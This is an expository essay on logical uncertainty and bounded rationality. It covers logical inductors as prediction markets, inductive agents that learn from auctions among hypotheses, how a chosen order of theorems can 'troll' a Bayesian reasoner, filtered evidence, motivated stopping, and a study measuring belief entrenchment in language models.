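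In one example, Dr. Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence makes three claims: that it is sunny and not windy, or sunny; that it is not both windy and sunny; and that it is sunny and windy, or windy. If Watson's first impression is a credence of 0.2, the bet is worth £20 to him, and he should prefer buying it at once to turning it down. But he can also think first. He sees that the first claim amounts to "it is sunny" and the last to "it is windy", while the middle one denies that it is both. His credence falls to 0 and he declines the bet.

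Watson's choice of what to attend to is also a choice under uncertainty. He could look at a new part of the sentence, go back to a part he has already analyzed, or enjoy a childhood memory. Elga and Rayo suppose he thinks that only looking at a new part is likely to teach him something. On that assumption, looking at a new part has the highest expected utility if he cares enough about the money.

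The theory avoids impossible states, but it makes Watson's uncertainty about logic look like uncertainty about language. Before he has done the reasoning, he gives some probability to states in which words like "and" and "or" don't work in the usual way. This is awkward for a case like that of Gottlob Frege, whose system of logic contained a contradiction he hadn't noticed. His mistake was about mathematics, not about what his words meant. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief is a pattern in the whole table, closely tied to what a person is disposed to say and do, and need not match the credences in any one row. They can therefore say that Frege had a false belief about mathematics, although no row gives that belief a high probability.

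Elga and Rayo also admit that the simplest version of their standard of competence is too strict. A card player may know that the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart, and a 1/52 chance of being both. This version then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 that the card is an ace or a heart, although we often wouldn't call a player irrational for getting this wrong. A better version would need something like Cherniak's ranking of inferences by difficulty, and Elga and Rayo expect that the details for people are too messy to describe concisely in mathematical terms.

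### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues criticize the strategy of relaxing the laws until people's credences fit. Besides Hacking, they discuss the philosophers Daniel Garber, who required coherence only for connectives such as "and" and "or", and Haim Gaifman, who restricted which entailments credences must respect. They object that such rules don't match anyone's actual ignorance, and that these proposals come without a theory of decision. Lipman's theory and Elga and Rayo's are about choice, so the second objection doesn't apply to them. But the first applies to Elga and Rayo's simple rule, as the card player shows.

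They themselves recommend conceding that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measuring how incoherent it is. Suppose a bookie's credences that each of three horses will win are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and one of the three must win. The bookie sells a ticket on each horse for 20, 30 and 40 cents, and the winning ticket pays $1. A gambler who buys all three spends 90 cents and collects $1, so the bookie is certain to lose 10 cents. The most the bookie could lose on each ticket separately is 80, 70 and 60 cents, or $2.10 in total. Dividing the sure loss by this total gives a rate of incoherence of about 5 percent.

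An incoherent bookie can still reason well or badly. Suppose someone now wants to bet on the third horse against the first, with all money returned if the second wins. A coherent bookie would set the price with the formula for conditional probability, which here gives 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or two-thirds. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the incoherent bookie can use the same formula without increasing the rate of loss.

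They also show that an incoherent agent can learn. Suppose the statistician does without the Stooge. She knows that she is estimating 2/π, which has only one possible value, but she still spreads her credence evenly between 0 and 1 and updates on the random points by the usual rule. With probability 1, her credences converge on the true value as the points accumulate, and her incoherence shrinks toward zero. So she can use ordinary methods to learn from a computation without pretending that she doesn't know what she is estimating.

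The result depends on a long series of independent random trials, with correct probabilities for each trial's outcomes given any value of the unknown quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation provides such a series, but most reasoning doesn't. For example, someone halfway through a proof has no series of random trials that bear on whether the theorem is true.

### Which credences are reasonable

Suppose that Savage's bettor, for no reason, starts with a credence of 0.99 that the remote digit is 7 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. This seems much less reasonable than giving each digit 0.1, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it using any of these theories. The ten credences add to 1, as Hacking requires. They also satisfy Icard's condition, because the bettor expects the calculation to come out at 7 with probability 0.99. Lipman would infer the bettor's probabilities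 from his choices without judging them. Elga and Rayo could put the credences in a row of the bettor's table, since no obvious logical relation rules them out. In Watson's case, they also just suppose what he initially thinks.

The measure of incoherence can even favor the odd bettor. For a single mathematical claim, Seidenfeld and colleagues' version of the measure is the distance between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the digit is 7, the odd bettor's credence that it is 7 scores 0.01 and the sensible bettor's scores 0.9, where lower is better. Neither of them can find out their score without calculating the digit.

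The sensible bettor has evidence from the digits of π already computed, in which 0 through 9 each appear about equally often. None of these accounts explains in general how the results of past computations should affect credences about computations that nobody has done yet. The theory of logical induction addresses that question.

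## Learning to predict conclusions before proving them

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a bounded agent could learn from the results of past computations, such as the known digits of π. It treats the agent's credences as prices in a market for mathematical sentences. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

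### The market in sentences

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence of some formal language. This price is its credence in the sentence. If a share in "the trillionth digit of π is 7" costs ten cents, the agent's credence is 0.1, and it will buy or sell shares at that price.

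Proofs come from a deductive process, a procedure that lists proved sentences. By day n it has listed a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, and it never removes any. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The agent takes this process as given and tries to predict which sentences it will list.

A trader is a program that each day produces a strategy for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. The trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

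Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so it isn't obvious what they are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the usual meanings of "and", "or" and "not". These are the plausible worlds on day n. A world can be plausible even if it conflicts with a theorem whose proof hasn't arrived, much as Hacking let a claim remain possible until someone recognizes that it is false. In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. The criterion is then as follows:

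- A trader exploits the market if the total value of its holdings, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.
- A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's possible losses peak on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 10 its ten shares are worth $10 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit. A trader that doubles its bet after every loss doesn't count as exploiting the market, even if it keeps winning in the end, because its possible losses along the way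 are unlimited.

A simpler market that paid out only when a proof arrived would have prices that only predict which sentences have proofs, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains. If neither a sentence nor its negation had a proof, both prices should fall to zero. Valuing shares in plausible worlds avoids this. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but don't settle A or B individually, and a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is proved, the $5 purchase is worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even though neither the A shares nor the B shares will ever pay out.

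A gambler who knows one digit that de Finetti's bookie doesn't can guarantee a profit against the bookie. A logical inductor can also lose money to such a gambler, but it still meets the criterion because traders may win any finite amount. The criterion considers only traders with limited computing time, so an agent can meet it without anticipating calculations that no efficient trader could carry out.

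### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm combines many traders into a single mixture and searches for prices at which the mixture can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm starts from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, and on day n it uses the first n. Some of these traders might run up unlimited losses, which could cancel out another trader's winnings. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget in a plausible world. It then divides the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the copies together can never lose more than $2.

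Suppose the mixture trades in only one sentence, and would buy shares at 40 cents and sell them at 70. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so at some price in between the mixture does neither, and the algorithm chooses that price. If the mixture would buy at any price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where nobody can profit from buying. If it would sell at any price, the algorithm sets the price at zero.

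When there are many sentences, the mixture's orders for one can depend on the prices of the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices for all of them still exist. The algorithm tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the mixture gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day in any world.

These gains add up to less than $1 over all time. If some trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The mixture contains a fixed fraction of that copy's trades, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. The other copies can lose at most $2, so the mixture's profit would also be unlimited. Since the prices keep that profit below $1, no trader can exploit the market.

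The ban on sudden jumps also deals with the paradoxical sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. The ban prevents this, so the algorithm can always find a price. Given one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's prices for them converge to 50 cents.

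### Predicting a slow program

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input and takes 10ⁿ days to run on input n. The axioms don't prove that it always gives one of these outputs, but the deductive process can prove the output for any particular input by running the program. By day 100, it has finished only inputs 1 and 2.

A logical inductor can predict the results of the other runs before they finish. By Garrabrant and colleagues' provability induction theorem, the inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows. The theorem applies to any sequence of provable sentences that a program can generate in polynomial time, however long their proofs are.

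This is because a patient trader would profit from any lower price. Suppose the price was below 95 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and start again. It would gain at least five cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk, so it would exploit the market. It might have to wait 10¹⁰⁰ days for its five cents, but the criterion doesn't penalize waiting.

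Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without proof. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could believe new ones long before he was able to prove them.

The individual outputs are harder to predict. Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 each come up a third of the time. Suppose also that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select inputs on which any of them is more or less common. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n for "the output on input n is 0" then converges to one-third. By the same theorem, a logical inductor's credence that a remote digit of π is 7 converges to 0.1, provided the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

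This explains what is wrong with starting from a credence of 0.99 that a remote digit is 7. An agent that did this for digit after digit would lose money to a simple trader, which could sell shares at 99 cents and pay out $1 on only a tenth of them, for an average gain of 89 cents per share. But the criterion only rules out doing this indefinitely, so an agent could have this credence on its first thousand days and still be a logical inductor.

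Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. In the long run, the prices on day n of the three possible outputs for input n add up to about $1, whether or not the outputs are equally common. If they kept adding up to less, a trader could profit by buying all three, since exactly one of them pays $1.

The price of each sentence converges over time. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents on every swing. The price of a provable sentence converges to $1 and that of a disprovable sentence to $0. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. So the price of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input" converges to less than $1, even though the agent becomes almost certain, for each new input, that the program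 will output one of those numbers.

Gaifman wanted an agent's credence in a generalization to approach 1 as the agent sees all the instances. A logical inductor doesn't do this, but Garrabrant and colleagues report a proof that no computable method can if it must also be consistent in a weak sense and avoid extreme credences in claims that have neither a proof nor a disproof.

### Calibration and trust in later credences

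An agent is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true. Suppose a logical inductor gives a credence each day to the next sentence in an efficiently computable sequence, and the deductive process eventually proves or disproves every sentence in it. If the credence is about 0.8 on infinitely many days, then the proportion of true sentences on those days converges to about 80 percent, provided it converges.

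The share of true sentences among those an agent gives the same credence may not converge, and then even a sensible agent can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even and all false otherwise, with a different digit for each cluster. An agent that can't predict the digits should have a credence of 0.5 in each sentence. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or about 90 percent. If the fifth is false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 are true, or about 10 percent.

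An agent deciding whether to think longer needs expectations about its later credences. Logical inductors come to satisfy a condition like Icard's without being designed to. As n grows, the credence an inductor gives the nth sentence on day n gets closer and closer to the credence it then expects to give that sentence on some later day, such as day 2ⁿ.

An agent can satisfy this condition without trusting its later credences. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture, and expects that tomorrow it will work out the answer but then believe the opposite. Its later credence will be 0 if the conjecture is true and 1 if it is false. These average 0.5, as Icard requires, but the agent has no reason to value tomorrow's credence.

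Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, which is roughly that if a logical inductor supposes it will later have a credence above 0.95 in a sentence, its present credence on that supposition is at least about 0.95. The exact theorem supposes only approximate knowledge of the later credence. With exact knowledge, the agent could sometimes do better than its later self, for instance on the sentence "my credence in this sentence on that day will be below 0.5". If it knew the later credence would be exactly 0.5, it could tell that the sentence was false.

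### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues agree with Savage that a good theory should take account of the resources that thinking uses, and say that theirs doesn't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that the algorithm does not "think about what to think about". The deductive process lists proofs in an order that doesn't depend on what the agent needs to know, and someone who controlled the order could influence the agent's credences along the way. The algorithm also simulates traders and searches for prices in the same way whether or not anything is at stake. If the person living below Cherniak's dam reasoned like this, nothing would direct their effort towards working out whether the dam will break.

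It also isn't practical. Finding prices requires a brute-force search through every possible list, and the theorems describe only what happens eventually. For the slow program, they guarantee that from some day onward, the price of the nth sentence on day n will be above 99 cents, but they don't identify that day.

No improvement to the algorithm could fully remove this limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every price below $1, a day after which a logical inductor's price for that sentence will stay above that level. If a program could calculate these deadlines, it could be used to determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. One would search for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after any deadline. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof.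 If it were unprovable, its price would converge to less than $1, so it would eventually be too low after some deadline.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a related limit. They look for one fixed set of probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, instead of prices that change from day to day. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. They then weaken the requirement by basing it on provability instead of truth. Formulas can define some probabilities that meet the weaker requirement, but programs still can't compute them.

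Logical inductors fit this pattern. A program can compute the price of any sentence on any given day, but no program can compute the limits that all the prices approach, since that would again reveal which sentences are unprovable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the more general point that the tree of logical implications outgrows any container, so any computable beliefs about logic can be expected to leave something out. It describes logical induction as "an early attempt".

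Another way to deal with guarantees that hold only in the long run is to measure how exploitable an agent is now. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes such a measure for language models, using a finite set of claims whose logical relations are known. A trader can buy or sell up to one share in total at prices set by the model's credences, and the model's exploitability is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. The trader can sell half a share in each for a total of 60 cents and must pay out exactly 50 cents, because exactly one of the two is true. The exploitability is therefore ten cents. The model should also give a claim the same credence regardless of the question's wording or language.

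Some versions of the proposed measure allow only limited classes of traders, so a model need not be safe from every possible bet. But the measure counts only guaranteed profits, so, like the earlier measure of incoherence, it doesn't distinguish an arbitrary credence of 0.99 in a remote digit from a sensible 0.1. A logical inductor learns the difference, but only over a long series of digits.

### Hypotheses that promise payoffs

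*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A version with limited compute may not find the proof in time. A logical inductor would have a credence about whether the opponent will cooperate before finding a proof, but using this credence to make a decision is harder than it seems.

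Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the obvious method, taking the prices as credences and choosing the option with the highest expected utility, fails because it is hard to judge what would happen if the agent chose differently. An agent that never takes an option never sees a result that could correct a wrong prediction about it. Occasionally choosing at random would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it. They propose a theory in which the agent learns what to choose without first forming credences.

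The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then finds out the reward for the option it chose. It also has a set of hypotheses, for instance all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised on them. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

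1. The average amount by which its estimates exceed its rewards is at most zero in the limit.
2. For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or its record falls toward minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. To satisfy both, an agent must take high promises seriously until tests show they are false, and must earn as much on average as it estimates.

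Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation that soon becomes too hard to carry out. In round t, one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount x, which can change from round to round. Assume the digits are 1 half the time and the agent can't predict them better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. Its record stays at zero because the reward always equals the promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Tests of this hypothesis give an average reward of 0.5, so its record doesn't fall toward minus infinity, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any other promise below 0.5.

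Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn what it estimates. It can do this only by taking the digit when the known amount x is below 0.5 and taking x when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. For example, if x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always taking x earns 0.45 on average and always taking the digit earns 0.5, but the agent learns to earn 0.55.

The argument about the known amount is a special case of a general theorem. Suppose every round includes an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate the minimum. Then the agent's average reward in the long run is at least the average of these minimums.

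This holds even when an option's value depends on what the agent chooses. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent that always took the better option would contradict itself, because if it knew it would take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. By the theorem, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5.

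Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, hypotheses bid by promising rewards, and none can bid more than its current wealth. The agent follows the winner's recommendation and uses the promised reward as its estimate of the actual one. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising 0.9 for a bet on the digits of π whose reward averages 0.5, it loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon has too little wealth to bid that much.

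Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so the overestimates it makes possible become negligible on average. But each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

### How far this covers the choice of computations

An option can itself be a plan for computing something. Suppose Icard's scientist has to predict ice every night, and the options are the four plans from the earlier example. Each plan's reward is reduced by the cost of computing, and the results are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the rewards from each plan vary unpredictably around a fixed average, another theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the scientist will eventually do at least as well on average as the best plan, which is to check first.

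But the theory is myopic, meaning the agent aims only for a high reward in the current round. If the scientist could spend tonight proving a lemma that would make every later calculation require less computation, the effort would lower tonight's reward and the later savings wouldn't be counted.

The agent's reward also doesn't depend on how much reasoning goes into its choice. It has to run the auction in every round, however little is at stake. Except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit must itself exceed that limit, although Oesterheld and colleagues show that the factor by which it does so can grow arbitrarily slowly.

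They require only that an agent learn from repeated decisions, because they think no theory could specify how it should use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours on a particular machine, to solve any problem it might face. Even their ideal agent may bet badly on the digits of π at first.

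## How the choice of inferences can mislead the reasoner

An agent that makes only valid inferences can still end up with badly mistaken credences, because its credences depend on which inferences it draws. Suppose a mathematician spends a year proving that a conjecture has strange consequences, and never checks whether its negation has equally strange ones. All the theorems are correct, but the mathematician may have come to doubt the conjecture only because of which theorems they chose to prove.

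### True theorems in a bad order

Abram Demski showed how far this can go. If an agent learns theorems by the usual rule for updating on evidence, someone who chooses which theorems it sees can push its credence in an unsettled claim as low or as high as they like. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, an online essay on the problem, calls this weakness "trollability". The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, and it assumes three things about the agent's credences:

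- A program can calculate them.
- They obey the laws of probability as far as truth tables can check, so the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- They never give probability 0 to a theorem of arithmetic.

When the agent sees a proof of a theorem, it drops the possibilities in which the theorem is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

For any claim a with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is some theorem t that the agent doesn't expect to be true if a is, meaning that P(t given a) is at most 1/2. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given a, and every disprovable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from disprovable sentences by calculating the agent's credences, and it would always finish with an answer. Logicians have proved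 that no program can do this.

Since t is a theorem, "a implies t" is a theorem too. Updating on it removes the possibilities in which a is true and t is false, which contain at least half of the agent's credence in a. It removes none of the possibilities in which a is false. The odds of a, meaning the credence in a divided by the credence in its negation, therefore fall by at least half:

new odds of a = P(t given a) × old odds of a ≤ ½ × old odds of a.

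If the agent starts with a credence of 1/2, the odds are 1:1. One step reduces them to at most 1:2, which is a credence of at most 1/3. The new credences still meet the three conditions, so another suitable theorem exists for the next step. After five steps the odds are at most 1:32 and the credence is at most 1/33.

The same trick can also raise the odds of a. There is a theorem that the agent thinks is at most 50 percent likely if a is false, and updating on "if a is false, then this theorem is true" at least doubles the odds of a. Ten such steps would raise odds of exactly 1:32 to at least 32:1, a credence of at least 32/33.

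It can be reasonable to doubt a claim because of a strange consequence. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less when they learn this. The trick misleads because the agent sees a proof that a implies t but no proof of t. Suppose its credence in a is 0.5, and its credence in t is 0.4 whether or not a is true. Learning that a implies t reduces its credence in a to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If it then learns t, its credence in a returns to 0.5.

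Once the agent has seen a given set of theorems, the order in which it saw them doesn't affect its credences. But there are always more theorems, and someone who controls the order can keep producing new implications before the agent recovers from the old ones. The agent's credence in some claims that arithmetic doesn't settle can swing up and down forever. Its credence in a provable claim could still be close to 0 just before it sees the proof. Logical inductors avoid endless swings because their prices converge whatever the order of proofs, but they don't update on theorems the way this agent does.

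Demski worried more about reasoners who mislead themselves than about malicious teachers. A bounded agent chooses what to prove next, and Demski asked whether it needs to follow some principle in choosing so that its own theorems don't mislead it. The result doesn't show that ordinary mathematicians are in much danger, because finding theorems that mislead takes a search directed at one particular claim. But a mathematician determined to discredit a conjecture may be doing roughly that kind of search.

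### Eisenstat's untrollable mathematician

Sam Eisenstat found a way to update on theorems that prevents the worst of this. As *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains, Eisenstat's agent has credences about which theorems it will see and when, as well as about which sentences are true. It imagines that nature announces sentences one at a time:

1. Every sentence S has a fixed positive probability μ(S), and these probabilities add up to 1.
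2. Nature draws each announcement at random using these probabilities, and draws again if a truth table shows that the sentence contradicts earlier announcements.
3. The agent's credence in S is the probability that S appears somewhere in the sequence.
4. When the agent sees a proof of S, it updates on the fact that nature announced S at that point in the sequence.

As long as the announcements haven't settled S, nature might announce S next, with probability at least μ(S). The agent's credence in S therefore can't fall below μ(S), however many unfavorable implications it has seen. Nature might also announce the negation of S next, so the credence can't rise above 1 − μ(not S). If μ(S) and μ(not S) are both 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99. With ordinary updating, seven of the steps described above would lower a credence of 1/2 to at most 1/129, which is below 0.01.

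The agent's credences also converge. Suppose the announcements never settle a certain claim, which nature has a 1 percent chance of drawing each time. Some finite set of sentences includes this claim and has all but 0.01 percent of the total probability. The agent is more than 99 percent confident that future draws will settle the claim before they include anything from outside the set, so its credence depends almost entirely on the logical relations within the set. There are only finitely many ways to assign true or false to the sentences in the set, so the announcements eventually rule out the last assignment they ever will. After that, new theorems can barely change the agent's credence in the claim. The same argument with larger sets shows that the changes eventually become as small as one likes.

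The assignments that the announcements eventually rule out depend only on which theorems appear. Two agents that eventually see the same theorems in different orders therefore approach the same credences.

This protection is limited. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. For nearly all sentences the bounds are extremely close to 0 and 1, so a troll has plenty of room to push the credence up and down for a while. The agent also never learns that someone is choosing its theorems. After a thousand announcements in a row that count against a claim, it still expects the next one to be a random draw from the same fixed probabilities. For the same reason, it doesn't come to expect more theorems of a kind it has often seen. Using truth tables to check announcements for contradictions also takes time that grows exponentially, as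 Cherniak's calculation showed.

### Asking why a result turned up

The trick works because the troll chooses which implications the agent sees. In the example with credences of 0.5 and 0.4, the agent gives "a implies t" a probability of 0.7. Its credence in a would fall to 2/7 if it learned that the implication was true, and rise to 1 if it learned that the implication was false, because an implication is false only when its first part is true. Its expected credence after finding out is therefore 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its current credence. So the agent has no reason to expect that checking an implication chosen at random will, on average, make it more doubtful. But the troll shows it only implications that the troll already knows are theorems, so the agent never sees a false one, which would have raised its credence.

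*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) analyzes the general mistake using a well-known puzzle. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed. A doesn't know which two, so A's credence in being executed is 2/3. A asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully says "B". If A simply rules out the possibility that B survives, A's credence in being executed falls to 1/2. But it would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had said "C", so A could have lowered it without asking.

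What A should believe depends on how the jailer decides what to say. Suppose the jailer tosses a coin when both B and C are going to die. He then says "B" half the time if A is the survivor, but every time if C is. Hearing "B" makes C twice as likely as A to be the survivor, so A's credence in dying stays at 2/3. Now suppose the jailer says "B" whenever that is true. Hearing "B" then reduces A's credence in dying to 1/2, but hearing "C" would mean that A was certain to die. The jailer says "B" with probability 2/3, so A's average credence in dying is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1, which is still 2/3.

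Ignoring the jailer's rule is harmless only if he was equally likely to say what he did in every case that his statement leaves open. Grünwald and Halpern show that conditions like this rarely hold. They also point out that taking the rule into account can be hard, because the agent needs probabilities for everything its source might have said in every possible situation, and it may not realize this until it has heard the message.

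People often select evidence because it supports a particular conclusion, which makes it filtered evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He can say only true things but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have.

Suppose the buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the box contains a diamond. There are two independent signs, each favorable with probability 2/3 if it does and 1/3 if it doesn't. The arguer knows both signs and mentions only one, choosing a favorable one if he can. A naive buyer treats the mentioned sign as if it were picked at random, while a more careful buyer knows how the arguer chooses.

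| What the arguer mentions | Probability | Naive buyer's credence | Careful buyer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favorable sign | 13/18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| An unfavorable sign | 5/18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The careful buyer discounts a favorable sign a little and takes an unfavorable one as proof that both signs are bad. This buyer's expected future credence equals their current credence, as Icard's condition requires. The naive buyer violates the condition, since anyone who knew how this buyer updates could predict that the conversation will, on average, raise the buyer's credence from 0.50 to 0.57. Even if the box is empty, the buyer's credence rises to 0.52 on average.

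Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can knowingly bias their own inquiry. Suppose a person who wants to doubt evolution reads a creationist book and avoids biology textbooks. They already expect the book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, and should already have allowed for them. The book should increase their doubts only if its case is stronger than expected, and should make them more confident in evolution if its case is weaker. For the same reason, a juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind.

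Salow's argument is about gathering new evidence. He leaves open whether a person could bias reasoning that only works out what their existing evidence supports, though he thinks it would be harder than it looks. It seems easier to allow for a prosecutor's selection than for one's own, because people often don't know why one argument occurred to them and another didn't. A mathematician who has forgotten which approaches failed is in much the same position as the naive buyer.

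### Stopping at a welcome conclusion

A reasoner can also select evidence by choosing when to stop. Suppose the buyer now examines the box alone, hoping for a diamond, and stops after finding one favorable sign. Half the time the first sign is favorable, and the buyer's credence is 2/3. With probability 2/9 the first sign is unfavorable and the second is favorable, so they cancel out and the credence is 1/2. With probability 5/18 both are unfavorable and the credence is 1/5. The average credence is still 1/2.

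Motivated stopping therefore doesn't bias a reasoner who gives full weight to everything they have examined, but it does bias one who remembers only the last sign. Like the naive buyer, that reasoner has a 13/18 chance of ending up with a credence of 2/3, and otherwise ends up with 1/3.

Even a reasoner who remembers everything can reach a particular level of confidence more often by choosing when to stop inquiring. Salow mentions someone who wants at least 0.9 support for the claim that they are popular, and stops inquiring as soon as they have it. If their credence starts at 0.5 and its expected final value is also 0.5, the probability of finishing at 0.9 or above is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. They get a good chance of reassurance but risk ending up much more pessimistic.

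People do seem to stop in this way. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, studied people who could gain by acting selfishly but also wanted to think of themselves as moral. Participants were more likely to keep gathering information if what they had seen so far indicated that the selfish option would harm others than if it indicated that the option was harmless. But Chen and Heese found no evidence that the selfish motive left the other people worse off. This makes some sense, because someone who keeps looking after bad news also ends up better informed.

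Everyday examples are harder to interpret. Patients are more likely to get a second opinion after bad news than after good news, but *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* points out that dire diagnoses are often also rare. A patient may reasonably want more evidence for an improbable diagnosis, whether or not it is unwelcome.

One can check for predictable changes of belief without knowing the right answers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested value questions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at its beginning and end on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict the change in belief from the starting belief. If the expected future belief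 equals the present one, the line's slope is zero. If, on average, beliefs that start at 0.8 rise to 0.85 and those that start at 0.2 fall to 0.15, the slope is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

They found widespread violations, with the models tending to move further toward their initial leaning. A model that started out too cautious and then found good reasons for its leaning could produce the same pattern. But on questions with known answers, higher scores went with less accurate conclusions, which suggests faulty reasoning. The score can't show whether a model searches for one-sided arguments or gives too much weight to those that support its initial leaning.

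### The optimizer's curse

Selection can mislead even an agent that has no preference about what it finds. An agent choosing among options often estimates the value of each and takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will tend to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

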